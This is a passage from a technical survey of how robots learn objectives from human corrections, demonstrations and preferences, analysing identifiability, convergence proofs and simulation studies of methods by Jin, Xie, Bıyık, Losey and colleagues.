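If the spread is small, the feedback determines the weights in principle, but small errors in the feedback can change the estimate a lot. Cha treats this sensitivity, uniqueness and regret as three separate questions. An online method with low regret can follow changing preferences, but it can't make an ambiguous objective identifiable.

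### Learning more from a person who makes mistakes

The person in Amin and colleagues' theorems never errs, so a demonstration reveals which option is best but not by how much. Someone who errs in a known way reveals more. Suppose a person repeatedly picks from A, B and C following the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities is then the difference between two scores:

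ln P(C) − ln P(A) = −0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂ = 1.1

ln P(C) − ln P(B) = 0.7w₁ − 0.3w₂ = 0.1

These two equations have exactly one solution, (1, 2), so the first table alone is now enough to find the true weights. If the person had always chosen C, t could have been anywhere between 3/7 and 7/3. If β is unknown, the equations still give the direction of the weights.

The exact solution requires exact probabilities. After 100 choices, the estimate of the second logarithm would have a standard error of about 0.22, more than twice the true value. The calculation also assumes that the Boltzmann model is correct. If people pick B more often because they see it first, the robot will infer a preference for uprightness.

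*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version for whole trajectories. It considers a maximum-entropy agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. If actions always have the same effects and there is a single starting state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. These probabilities therefore determine the rewards of all feasible trajectories, up to a constant. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability.

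Weak identifiability can fail when chance affects outcomes. In one counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state is worth 10 points more than the others, but the agent can't steer towards it, so it behaves as if all states were equal and its behaviour doesn't reveal any preference.

Strong identifiability means finding the reward of every step, again up to a constant. This requires trajectories diverse enough that the step rewards can be worked out from the total rewards. A robot arm that can only alternate between picking up and putting down doesn't meet this condition. Adding a point to every pick-up and subtracting one from every put-down changes the totals of all trajectories of the same length equally, so the change can't be detected from behaviour.

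Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the same kind of agent without assuming that actions have certain effects. They start from complete knowledge of its policy π, meaning the probability of each action a in each state s. Even then, for any function v that assigns a value to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

explains the policy perfectly. Here s′ is the next state, λ is the strength of the bonus for unpredictability, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 unknown rewards but only 400 independent probabilities, which leaves 100 values free.

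The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 goes left rather than right 73% of the time. Going left must be worth one point more in total than going right. The agent may get that point immediately, or it may get 1.11 points one step later. We could tell the two explanations apart by observing an otherwise identical agent with γ = 0.5, which would still go left 73% of the time in the first case but only 64% in the second.

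Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations are generally enough if the agents share one reward and face discount factors or transition probabilities that differ in a sufficiently rich way. The reward is then unique up to a constant, unless no reward explains both policies. Amin and colleagues need more tasks because the person in their setting reveals only an order. But Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ and the exact probability of every action, including very rare ones, which is far more than a robot can learn from five corrections.

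### When ambiguity is harmless

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will use the objective for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. They describe a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into observations, and a use as a function g that turns a reward into a result, such as an optimal policy. With unlimited data, a sensible learner ends up with some reward that produces the same observations as the true one. The ambiguity is harmless for the intended use if

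f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂)

for all rewards r₁ and r₂. Each function sorts the possible rewards into groups that it can't tell apart, and the condition requires every group of f to fit inside a group of g.

If a person always picks C at the first table, the robot can infer only that t is between 3/7 and 7/3. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only works at that table, because every value in that range leads to C. It matters if the robot will also choose between D and E, because the correct choice there changes at t = 4/3. Observing the person's choices at both tables narrows the range enough to make both uses safe. The range would still be too wide for telling a manufacturer how much clearance the owner would give up for a level cup.

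Some ambiguities, such as potential shaping, are harmless in every environment. Potential shaping assigns each state a number. It then changes the reward for each step by adding the next state's discounted number and subtracting the current state's number. Nearly all of these changes cancel along any trajectory, so the optimal policies stay the same.

Others are harmless only while the environment doesn't change. According to Skalse and colleagues, the reward for an impossible transition can take any value without affecting behaviour. If a raised rim prevents a cup from ever rolling off a table, a robot can't learn from data collected at that table how bad a fall would be. It can behave perfectly there but may not at a table without a rim. Skalse and colleagues also show that if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some use, so is everything derived from it, which means later computation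 can't fix the problem.

### Accurate scores can still lead to bad choices

Some systems learn a score from recorded trajectories and are judged by how well they predict the scores of other recordings. A low average prediction error guarantees less about behaviour than low regret does. Suppose there are 100 possible trajectories, all equally common in the data. The learned score is exactly right for 99 of them, the best of which is worth 2.1. The last one knocks over a vase and is worth −3, but its learned score is 2.2. The average error is only 0.052, but a robot that picks the trajectory with the highest learned score knocks over the vase and has a regret of 5.1.

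The regret of such a robot is at most the error on the best trajectory plus the error on the one it chooses. With N equally common trajectories, this is at most N times the average error, or 5.2 in the example. Regret therefore goes to zero if the average error does, but an arm has millions of possible trajectories, so the average error would have to be tiny for this bound to guarantee low regret. The error on the chosen trajectory also tends to be larger than average, because choosing the highest score favours trajectories whose scores are too high.

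Coactive learning partly protects against this, because the robot shows the person the trajectory it overrates. The person would correct the trajectory with the vase, and after a few rounds the error would stop affecting the robot's choices. A robot that learned only from recordings would get no correction before it moved.

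## Proofs that the learned objective itself converges

A robot can have low regret without learning the true weights, so Jin and colleagues looked for a guarantee about the weights. Their robot keeps a region of possible weights, and every correction cuts off a part where the true weights can't be. They prove that the region's volume shrinks exponentially. They treat this as convergence to the true objective, but as with the earlier cutting-plane methods, a shrinking volume does not guarantee a small error. Most later methods avoid this problem by guaranteeing something else.

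### Using only the direction of a push

The robot in this method minimises a cost instead of maximising a score. The cost is a weighted sum of features along the trajectory plus a fixed final cost, such as the squared distance from the goal. A person pushes the robot at some moment during the motion, and the robot records the direction of the push but ignores its size. The push must point downhill on the true cost:

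−∇J(u, w⋆) · a > 0

Here u is the robot's planned sequence of inputs (such as motor torques), w⋆ is the vector of true weights, and a is the push, padded with zeros at all other moments. The gradient ∇J points in the direction in which the cost J rises fastest.

Suppose the robot with the coffee only has to decide how far to swing around the laptop. The cup's position s is 0 directly over the laptop and 1 as far out as the arm can reach, which tips the cup. The cost is w(1 − s)² + s². The first term penalises closeness to the laptop, and the second penalises tilt with a fixed weight of 1. The person cares half as much about the laptop as about tilt, so the true w is 0.5. The best position is w/(1 + w), or 1/3 for this person. If the robot plans to pass at 0.6, every push towards the laptop is valid, however hard.

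Methods that use the size of a push need the corrected position to be better than the original. If the cup starts at 0.6, the person can move it by up to 0.53 before it goes so far past 1/3 that it ends up worse, but if it starts at 0.36, they can move it by only 0.05. Valid directions, however, always make up half of the input space.

The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the person still has to choose the correct half, and few people could see that 0.36 is too wide and 0.31 too narrow. The directional condition is also sometimes the stricter one. If the cup would be better off on the far side of the laptop, a push that way raises the cost at first, even though it ends at a lower cost. Jin and colleagues therefore require all corrections to aim for the same local minimum.

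People also push in the wrong direction by accident. The robot can average several pushes on the same planned motion before it updates, and then only the average has to point downhill. However, the theory's condition applies to the expected push, and the average of three or four actual pushes may still point the wrong way.

The method uses corrections to the robot's inputs, so a force on a robot arm's hand must first be converted into joint torques. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) also allows corrections to the states in a plan, such as a request for higher acceleration at one step. Jin and colleagues avoid state corrections because a robot with too few motors may be unable to carry them out.

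### From a push to a linear inequality

The cost is linear in the weights, so its gradient is too:

∇J(u, w) = Hw + g

The matrix H records how a small change in each input would change each feature, including the effects on all later motion. The vector g does the same for the final cost. Inserting this into the condition on the push gives

(Hᵀa) · w⋆ + a · g < 0

Only w⋆ is unknown to the robot here, so each push shows which side of a plane the true weights lie on. Pushing ten times harder multiplies both terms by ten, so the plane doesn't move. Unlike in Bajcsy and colleagues' method, the robot also doesn't need to guess an intended trajectory.

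The plane always passes through the robot's current guess, because the robot planned its motion to minimise the cost under its own weights. The gradient is therefore zero under those weights, which makes the left side of the inequality zero too. In the coffee example, a push towards the laptop means that w⋆ is below s/(1 − s), which is the robot's current w.

With one weight, the method is a binary search. Suppose the robot knows at first only that w is between 0 and 3.

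| Correction | Robot's w | Position s | Push | Range left for the true w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | towards the laptop | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.43 | towards the laptop | 0 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.27 | away from the laptop | 0.375 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.36 | towards the laptop | 0.375 to 0.5625 |

### Choosing the next guess

With several weights, the next cut passes through the robot's guess at an angle determined by the push. If the guess is near a corner of the region, the cut may remove only a sliver, but a guess near the middle guarantees that the cut removes a reasonable share at any angle.

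Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, which standard convex optimisation software can find. The centre of gravity has a better guarantee but is harder to compute. The centre of the largest ball is easy to compute but, unlike the ellipsoid's centre, it moves relative to the region when the units of a feature change.

For r weights, they cite a 1988 theorem by Sergei Tarasov that each cut through this centre leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. The robot stops when the volume is no larger than that of a cube with sides of 2ε, where ε is the chosen accuracy. If every weight starts between −R and R, this takes at most

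K = r ln(R/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections. Jin and colleagues' simulated pendulum has r = 4, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, so K is 54.4, which rounds up to 55. Their simulated two-joint arm has r = 5 and R = 4, which gives 83. The weights in both simulations actually start between 0 and R, so the same argument would give 45 and 68.

When the number of features, r, is large, the limit on corrections grows roughly as r² ln(R/ε). A robot with Jain and colleagues' 219 features and the pendulum's R and ε could need about 187,000 corrections. Using the centre of gravity would reduce this to about 1,900.

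The fraction 1 − 1/r can't be right for two weights, where it would mean that every cut removes at least half of the area. If the first cut divides a square region along its diagonal, a triangle remains. The largest ellipse in a triangle is centred at the triangle's centre of gravity, and a cut through that point parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area. This example does not contradict the formula for three or more weights. With two weights, the number of corrections changes, but the area still shrinks exponentially, because each cut removes half of the ellipse and the whole region fits inside a copy of the ellipse twice as large.

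### A small volume does not mean a small error

Jin and colleagues suggest reading ε as an indicator of how far the robot's guess is from the true weights. But the stopping rule limits only the volume. In the pendulum example, the robot may stop at a volume of 0.0016, and a box with one side of 5 and three sides of 0.068 meets that limit. The guess at the box's centre could be 2.5 from the true weights, which is 25 times ε.

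Regions like this arise when two features always change together, like the notebook next to the laptop. Suppose the true weights are 1 for the laptop and 0 for the notebook. The two features have identical columns in H, so every inequality depends only on the sum of their weights. Even if the person corrects the tiniest errors, the region can shrink only to the line of weights that add up to 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its volume goes to zero, as the theorem predicts, but the robot's guess settles near (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the true weights.

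If there is no fixed final cost, g is zero and the inequalities can't determine the scale of the weights. This also leaves a long region with no volume, but it is harmless.

The guess converges only if the region becomes narrow in every direction, which requires pushes and motions that vary enough to produce cuts at many angles. The assumptions don't guarantee this variety. In Jin and colleagues' simulations, covered in the next section, the weights did converge to the true ones, so the cuts there evidently varied enough.

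### When the person has nothing left to correct

The theorem also counts only rounds in which the person gives a valid correction. Once the robot's motion is optimal under the true cost, the gradient is zero and no correction can point in a direction that lowers that cost. The region then stops shrinking, even if it is still large.

This may matter less than it seems, at least for a person with perfect judgement. If the robot's motion is optimal under both its own weights w and the true weights w⋆, then Hw + g = 0 and Hw⋆ + g = 0, so H(w − w⋆) = 0. If the columns of H are independent, w must equal w⋆. Such a person can therefore stop giving feedback too early only if some combination of features has no effect on the gradient at that motion, as with the laptop and the notebook.

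Real people stop much sooner because they can't see small errors. After the four corrections in the table, the robot's next guess for w is 0.47 and the cup passes at 0.32 instead of 0.33. If the full range of s is 30 cm, the cup is about 4 mm from where the person wants it. Most people would be satisfied, although the true w could still be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.5625.

The simulated person in Jin and colleagues' tests computed each push from the true gradient, and so could correct errors that no real person would see. Jin and colleagues report that the motion usually converges well before the weights, and take this as a sign that ε can safely be small. The early convergence also suggests that a real person will probably stop long before the 55th correction, so the guarantee may never apply.

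### Aiming for a set of acceptable weights

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, a team that includes Jin, use directional corrections to teach a safety constraint. The robot already knows the cost J of its task. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and plans again. A planned stretch ξ counts as safe if

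φ₀(ξ) + w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w_rφ_r(ξ) ≤ 0

Xie and colleagues fix the weight on φ₀ at 1 to remove the ambiguity of scale.

If G is the left side of the constraint, the robot minimises J − γ ln(−G). The second term grows without limit as G approaches zero, which keeps the robot away from the boundary, and γ sets the strength of this term. A valid push must point downhill on the combined cost. Close to the boundary the safety term dominates, which fits the observation that a driver about to hit something stops thinking about the destination. Xie and colleagues also assume that people correct the robot while its plan is still safe in their view, since a correction after a crash comes too late. Each push therefore gives two linear inequalities, one for its direction and one for the safety of the plan.

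This theorem differs from the earlier one mainly in not requiring a single vector of true weights. Instead, the person has a set of acceptable weights that contains a ball of radius ρ, and every push must be valid for every point in the ball. Xie and colleagues introduce the set because a person's idea of safety can vary from moment to moment, but it also fixes the volume argument. No cut can remove any part of the ball, so the region can never become smaller than the ball. Endless corrections would eventually make it smaller, so the corrections must stop, which in this theorem means that one of the robot's guesses is acceptable.

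The number of corrections is at most

K = ln(initial volume / volume of the ball) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

rounded up. For a pendulum with two weights, an initial square with sides of 8 and a ball of radius 0.02, this gives 16. Xie and colleagues print 17.28 because they leave π out of the area of the ball. If every cut left 5/9 of the area, as it can in a triangle, the limit would be 19.

The limit is much looser with more weights. In one test, a drone has 20 weights, each of which starts within a range of 180. Even for a ball of radius 10, the formula allows about 1,200 corrections, whereas people in the tests needed only tens. Nobody knows the true ρ in advance, so the designer has to guess a value that is small enough.

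It is a strong assumption that each push is valid for the whole ball. When the notebook is next to the laptop, a cut through (0.5, 0.5) also passes through the true weights, (1, 0), and splits any ball around them, so the theorem can't apply to such a ball. It can apply to a ball around (0.5, 0.5) if the person is happy with how the robot behaves under those weights on the tables it meets. Xie and colleagues therefore guarantee that the robot will become acceptable to the person, but this gives little assurance about its behavior on tables where the laptop and the notebook lie apart.

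### Detecting that the starting region was wrong

All these arguments require the right weights to be in the initial region. Xie and colleagues prove that if the acceptable ball lies entirely outside it, the remaining region shrinks to a set with no volume on the boundary of the initial box as the number of corrections grows without limit.

To see why, suppose a point inside the box survives every cut. The ball outside the box also satisfies every inequality, because each push is valid for it. Linear inequalities that hold at two points hold everywhere between them, so all the line segments from the surviving point to the ball survive too. These segments form a cone, and the part inside the box has positive volume. But the cuts reduce the surviving volume in the box to zero, so no point inside the box can survive.

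In the coffee example, suppose the designer had allowed only values of w from 0 to 0.4. The person would keep pushing away from the laptop, and the robot's guesses would be 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. Xie and colleagues' algorithm checks for this pattern. If the guess is very close to the edge of the initial region after the maximum number of corrections, the algorithm reports that the region was probably wrong.

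They describe this as certifying misspecification, but the theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many corrections, and the practical test can give both false positives and false negatives. For example, acceptable weights just inside a wall of the box would also trigger it. The proof also requires a ball of acceptable weights outside the box. If the robot lacks the relevant feature, there may be no acceptable weights anywhere, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

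The test can also miss a false push. Suppose the person accidentally pushes away from the laptop in the first round of the table. The robot concludes that w is between 1.5 and 3. All later pushes are correct, so its guesses fall from 2.25 to 1.875 and eventually almost to 1.5. This value is far from both ends of the original range, so the test detects no error, but the cup passes at 0.6 permanently.

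### Cutting with batches of selections

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to selections and to scores computed by neural networks. The person sees two trajectories and picks one. The robot keeps only the networks that score the chosen trajectory at least as high as the other. The boundary of such a cut is curved, so the robot can't describe the remaining region exactly. Instead it keeps a sample of 16 networks that agree with the answers so far.

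The robot asks only about pairs on which the remaining networks disagree, so either answer rules out some networks. If the person never makes a mistake, the number of questions needed grows only with ln(1/ε), where ε is now the share of pairs on which the learned score predicts the wrong answer. With randomly chosen pairs, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

The gain comes from asking in batches, each large enough that, with high probability, it at least halves the share of pairs on which any of the remaining networks disagree. The batch size depends on how flexible the network is and on how quickly disagreement spreads among networks close to the right one. The networks in the experiments have more than 130,000 parameters, so the theory probably requires far more questions than the 300 to 1,500 that the experiments used.

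The guarantee covers predictions, but not how far the learned parameters are from the true ones. A network that confuses the laptop with the notebook still predicts every answer correctly as long as the two are kept together. A low error also applies only to pairs from one particular distribution. As the vase example in the previous section showed, a score can be right about nearly all trajectories and still overrate the one the robot chooses.

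A single false answer permanently removes the true objective, just as a single false push does, so Xie and colleagues make the cuts more cautious. If at most two answers in a batch of ten can be false, the robot keeps every network that agrees with at least eight. The true objective agrees with all the correct answers, so it is never removed.

The cautious version may never eliminate a wrong network that disagrees with the person on only two questions in each batch. The theory doesn't quantify this drawback, because the proof covers only the survival of the true objective, and the limit on the number of questions assumes that all answers are correct. Someone also has to choose the maximum share of false answers in advance, and if the real share is higher in even one batch, the true objective can be eliminated.

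### Choosing which trajectories to compare

Volume removal, an established method for choosing a robot's questions, selects the question whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the robot's belief about the weights. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) prove that showing the person the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under this method, even though the answer reveals nothing about the weights.

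If a question offers two identical trajectories, the person picks each with probability 1/2, regardless of the person's weights. The answer therefore halves the robot's belief in every set of weights. This removes half of the total volume, the most any two-option question can remove on average. But rescaling the belief to add up to 1 restores what the robot believed before. As in the directional method, the volume shrinks without the robot learning anything.

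Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's average uncertainty. If the trajectories are identical, both uncertainties are one bit and the gain is zero. If half of the plausible weights clearly favour one trajectory and half the other, the robot's uncertainty is one bit and the person's is zero, so the gain is one bit. The method therefore tends to select questions that people find easy. For example, a robot learning how fast a car should merge into traffic would not ask a person to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour.

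Choosing questions by information gain optimizes only the next question, and Bıyık and colleagues say they have no guarantee for the whole sequence. Volume removal has one, but only for the volume removed, which they say reveals little about learning. They also give a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, the robot should stop when even the best question's penalty exceeds the information it would provide. A robot that follows this rule can still stop with poor weights if the penalties for the remaining questions are too high.

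They also argue that collecting demonstrations before asking questions provides at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof works for a single question. For several, it assumes that choosing the best question each time also gives the best total, but they say information gain doesn't guarantee this.

### When an update moves towards the true weights

The last approach is to keep the fast gradient update from earlier sections and work out which corrections move the learned weights closer to the true ones. In *StROL* (2023), Losey and co-authors treat the learned weights as a dynamical system, like a ball rolling in a bowl, with the person's true weights as the resting point. They then use Lyapunov analysis, which involves looking for a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest.

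For the perceptron update, a natural choice is the squared distance from the true weights, which also appeared in the proof for online gradient descent. An update with learning rate α reduces this distance if α‖Δ‖² is less than twice the total error, (w⋆ − w) · Δ. When the robot with weights (3, 1) proposes A and the person answers with C, the total error is 1.3 and ‖Δ‖² is 0.58, so any learning rate below about 4.5 moves the weights closer to the true ones. A correction that points the wrong way makes (w⋆ − w) · Δ negative and moves the weights farther from the true ones at any learning rate.

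Losey and co-authors use such conditions to modify an existing learning rule so that it converges for a larger set of human inputs. This should help with noisy or clumsy corrections, but the guarantee still depends on what the person does. With a learning rate of 1, the correction above changes the weights from (3, 1) to (2.7, 1.7), reducing their distance from (1, 2) from 2.24 to 1.73. The robot now proposes C, the person accepts it, and the weights stay at (2.7, 1.7).

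## Simulations in which the true objective is known

In a simulation, a program replaces the person and computes feedback from weights the researchers chose. The researchers can therefore calculate how far the robot's weights are from the true ones, how much worse its trajectory scores than the best one, and how far apart the two trajectories are. With real people, researchers can assign an objective and score the robot against it, but they can't check that a participant's pushes followed it.

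### Three measures of error

Jin and colleagues compute three quantities after every correction:

weight error = ‖w − w⋆‖²

regret = w⋆ · [φ(ξ) − φ(ξ⋆)]

trajectory error = ‖ξ − ξ⋆‖²

Here ξ is the robot's trajectory, ξ⋆ is the best trajectory under the true weights, and φ adds up the features along a trajectory. The regret formula reverses the order of its terms because the robot minimises a cost. The weights need no rescaling because the fixed final cost already sets their scale.

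The coffee example from the previous section shows how much the three measures can differ. The cost is w(1 − s)² + s², and the person's w is 0.5. A robot with w = 0.75 carries the cup past the laptop at s = 0.43 instead of 0.33. Its weight error is 0.063, but its trajectory error is only 0.009 and its regret is 0.014.

The regret formula leaves out the fixed part of the cost, so the regret it gives can have the wrong sign. In the coffee example, the fixed part is the tilt, s². Without it, the robot's regret would be −0.059, because the formula counts the extra clearance in the robot's favor but leaves out the extra tilt. A pendulum that hung motionless instead of swinging up would also have negative regret. The formula is still reliable when the robot's trajectory matches the best one, because the regret is then zero with or without the fixed part.

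### The pendulum comparison

Jin and colleagues' pendulum starts at rest and has about six seconds to swing upright. Its four features are the squared angle, the angle, the squared angular velocity and the squared torque, each with a true weight of 0.5. The fixed final cost penalises any remaining distance from upright and any remaining speed.

The simulated person picks a random moment in the motion, computes how the true cost would change with the torque at that moment, and pushes in the direction that lowers it. The directional method uses only the sign of this push. For comparison, Jin and colleagues ran the magnitude-based update that Jain and colleagues share with Bajcsy and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.0002. (They print this update with a plus sign, which is right for a score but wrong for a cost. The falling regret suggests that their code had the correct sign.)

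They repeated the comparison with three sizes of push.

| Size of push | Weights under the magnitude-based update | Regret and trajectory error under the same update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | settled on wrong values | fell to zero, then rose sharply after about 30 corrections |
| 0.001 | settled on wrong values | fell to zero with no later rise |
| 0.0008 | converged slowly | converged slowly with no later rise |

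The directional method found the true weights in all three cases, and its regret and trajectory error went to zero. The weights converged after about 20 corrections and the trajectory after about 10.

The two larger pushes show that regret can vanish even when the robot has not found the true objective, but experiments on a single pendulum can't establish how often this happens.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrong weights produce the same trajectory as the true ones. An exact match would require some combination of the four features to have no effect on the gradient, as the previous section showed. A near match is easier to explain. The angle and its square both grow as the pendulum swings up, so too little weight on one can partly make up for too much on the other. The remaining error may have been too small to notice.

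### How far the comparison can be trusted

Jin and colleagues attribute the late rise in regret to over-correction: a push of 0.00125 is too large once the motion is nearly right. But the experiment can't separate the effect of too large a push from that of too high a learning rate. For small pushes, the difference in features is proportional to the size of the push, so a push of 0.00125 with a learning rate of 0.0002 changes the weights about as much as a push of 0.001 with a rate of 0.00025. A learning rate that decreased over time might have prevented the rise. The simulations also drew new moments of correction for each push size, so chance may explain some of the differences.

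Jin and colleagues, who proposed the competing method, chose the magnitude-based update's learning rate of 0.0002 "for best performance". They don't say which push size or which of the three measures they tuned it for. A developer of the magnitude-based update might have found a better setting.

The simulated person also pushes as hard for a tiny error as for a large one, which suits the directional method unusually well. Real people would probably push more gently as the motion improved, and then stop. That would help the magnitude-based update, but the directional method would lose the late corrections it uses to determine the weights precisely.

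The true weights were also a convenient choice. The directional method starts at the centre of the allowed region, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which is five times the true weights. Its first guess therefore had the right trade-offs among the four features, and only their importance relative to the final cost was wrong. Later guesses moved away from these proportions, so the method still had to recover them, but unequal true weights would have made a more convincing test.

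A second simulation has the same limitation. A two-joint arm had to reach a target pose. Its objective had five features (each joint's angle and squared angle, and the squared torque), each with a true weight of 1. The first guess was exactly twice the true weights. The directional method again converged to the true weights, but Jin and colleagues did not run the magnitude-based update on this arm.

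### Simulated people who guide a cup

The magnitude-based update can recover the true weights under easier conditions. Losey and colleagues simulated a point robot carrying coffee in a plane, with three features: path length, height above the table and distance from the person. They fixed the weight on path length and started the other two at 0; their true values were 0.5 and 0. Whenever the robot strayed too far from the desired path, the simulated person guided it exactly back to that path. Both the all-at-once and one-at-a-time versions of the update reached the true weights.

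The robot had only two weights to learn, and the person's corrections were always the right size because they ended on the desired path. Jin and colleagues' robot had to learn four weights from pushes of a fixed size. Either difference could explain why similar updates found the true weights in one simulation but not in the other.

Losey and colleagues then simulated a clumsy person who pushed with random errors and tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. The all-at-once robot inferred that the person wanted the cup close to them, which the person then had to undo. Over 100 runs, the person corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. This test favours one-at-a-time learning, because only one weight needed to change and the person's systematic error affected a feature they didn't care about.

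Another simulation by Losey and colleagues measured both the learned weight and regret. As described earlier, the simple update had slightly higher regret than the full QMDP solution when the person pushed as the robot's model predicted. They also tried a person who ignored the model and guided the robot back to the desired path. The full solution learned more about the true weight and again had lower regret, partly because the person corrected it at one fewer timestep. Both methods had far less regret than a compliant robot that learned nothing.

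Li and colleagues also used simulated robots to study sequences of corrections, but real people steered the robots through a web browser. The researchers measured only how often the robot picked the right objective from a short list, not any of the three errors.

### Learning a score without given features

The method described earlier for combining demonstrations, corrections and preferences trains neural networks instead of adjusting a few weights. Two networks with very different weights can score every trajectory identically, so weight error is not a useful measure here. Its developers measured only the regret of the final trajectory.

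In the first test, 15 simulated people each gave six pieces of feedback to teach a seven-joint arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences led to lower regret than six of one type or three each of two types. Six corrections also led to lower regret than six demonstrations. The simulated people could base a correction on what the robot had just learned, but they gave all six demonstrations before it had learned anything.

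With all three types of feedback, the networks did about as well as a Bayesian method that already knew the relevant features. The difference was not significant (p = 0.548), though a test with 15 simulated people could easily miss a modest one.

A second set of simulations varied what the robot knew in advance. Ten simulated people each gave a six-joint arm one demonstration and 19 corrections. Two features mattered in each of three tasks. One was always the distance to the goal, and the other was the height above the table, the distance from a laptop or the tilt of a cup, depending on the task.

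| What the robot knew | Networks compared with the coactive update after 20 pieces of feedback |
|---|---|
| Both features | similar regret for table and laptop, higher for the cup |
| Only the distance to the goal | similar regret for the table, lower for laptop and cup |
| Neither feature | lower regret in all three tasks |

When the coactive robot knew only about the goal, it treated every correction as information about the goal. If someone moved the cup away from the laptop, the robot had no way to represent the reason. The networks could learn the missing property from the arm's position, but this flexibility was a disadvantage when the features were known, because the networks still had to learn how those features mattered.

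The largest simulation had 500 simulated people, each with randomly chosen weights on three features. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two trajectories was better. Bıyık and colleagues' method had the lowest regret when it had all three features. When one was missing, its performance got worse with more answers, because it used those answers to adjust the two weights it had. The networks had lower regret by the end, and they learned faster from questions chosen to be informative than from random ones.

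### False answers

In those simulations, people's mistakes were mostly small departures from the best choice. Xie and colleagues instead tested their batch-cutting method with wrong answers. Their simulated person compared two trajectories at a time by the true objective, and the researchers then reversed up to 30% of the answers, chosen at random within each batch of ten.

The competing method fitted neural networks to all the answers using a standard model of noisy choice. Xie and colleagues had a planner produce a new motion from each learned objective, and scored the motion by the true objective. The table gives this score as a percentage of the score the same planner achieved when given the true objective.

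| Task | Standard method, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | Standard method, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 96% | 93% | 29% | 75% |
| Walking on two legs | 94% | 97% | 59% | 88% |
| Humanoid standing up | 51% | 64% | 33% | 51% |

The two methods performed similarly on the first two tasks when all the answers were correct, but false answers hurt the standard method much more. The shortfall from 100% is a form of regret, although it compares the robot with what the planner could achieve rather than with the best possible motion.

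Batch cutting was less robust in a task where a four-legged robot had to stand on its back legs. The planner scored −31 with the true objective. Batch cutting scored −44 with correct answers and −76 when 20% were false, so its shortfall more than tripled, from 13 to 45. The standard method's shortfall rose from 31 to 70.

Xie and colleagues also set the maximum share of false answers that their algorithm allowed for equal to the actual share, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people. In a separate walking test with 20% false answers, allowing for 30% made little difference, but allowing for none reduced performance considerably.

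Spreading the errors evenly over the batches probably helped too. If each answer had independently had a 20% chance of being false, about a third of the batches would have contained more than two false answers out of ten, violating the assumption behind the guarantee. Real mistakes are also more likely when two trajectories are nearly equally good, and the algorithm may often choose such pairs because it seeks out those on which its networks disagree.

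### Simulations compared with the proofs

The magnitude-based results on the pendulum fit the coactive theorem, which allows both the wrong weights and the late rise in regret.

The directional method did better in simulation than its proof guarantees. The proof allows up to 55 corrections on the pendulum. After 20 corrections, it guarantees only that the remaining region has at most the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides of 1.19, which is large compared with true weights of 0.5. If every correction had removed half of the region, the sides would have been 0.16. The actual cuts were therefore probably closer to halving the region than to the worst case.

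The simulated person pushed at random moments, which probably helped the weights converge, because pushes at different stages of the swing produce cuts at different angles. A real person might keep correcting the same conspicuous moment and leave some combinations of weights almost untested.

When some answers are false, the proof for batch cutting covers only whether the true objective survives, so the evidence that the robot still behaves reasonably well comes from the simulations. In the humanoid simulations, keeping the true objective wasn't enough. Even when every answer was correct and the algorithm could not have discarded the true objective, the robot reached only 64% of the score that the planner achieved with that objective.

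## Studies with people teaching real and simulated robots

A study with people can measure how the robot moves after teaching, what the person thinks of it, and what weights it has learned, which are the hardest of the three to judge.

In some studies, researchers assign the objective, usually by showing every participant the desired path. They can then score the robot against that objective, but participants are teaching someone else's preference. Participants can also push the robot back onto the path they saw without thinking about trade-offs, and many different weights in the objective may produce that path. Other researchers let people teach what they like and then rate the result. These ratings reflect participants' own preferences but don't reveal the underlying weights.

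| Study | People | Who set the objective | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 7 | each participant | ratings of the robot's motion, time, amount of feedback |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | 10 | the experimenters | motion, effort, opinion |
| Losey and colleagues, second study | 12 | the experimenters | weights, motion, effort, opinion |
| Jin and colleagues | 17 | the experimenters (avoid an obstacle) | success, number of corrections, opinion |
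| Xie and colleagues | 15 | the experimenters (avoid an obstacle, pour water) | success, number of corrections |

Most of these 61 people were students or others at the researchers' own universities, and many had technical backgrounds.

### Expert ratings of trajectories

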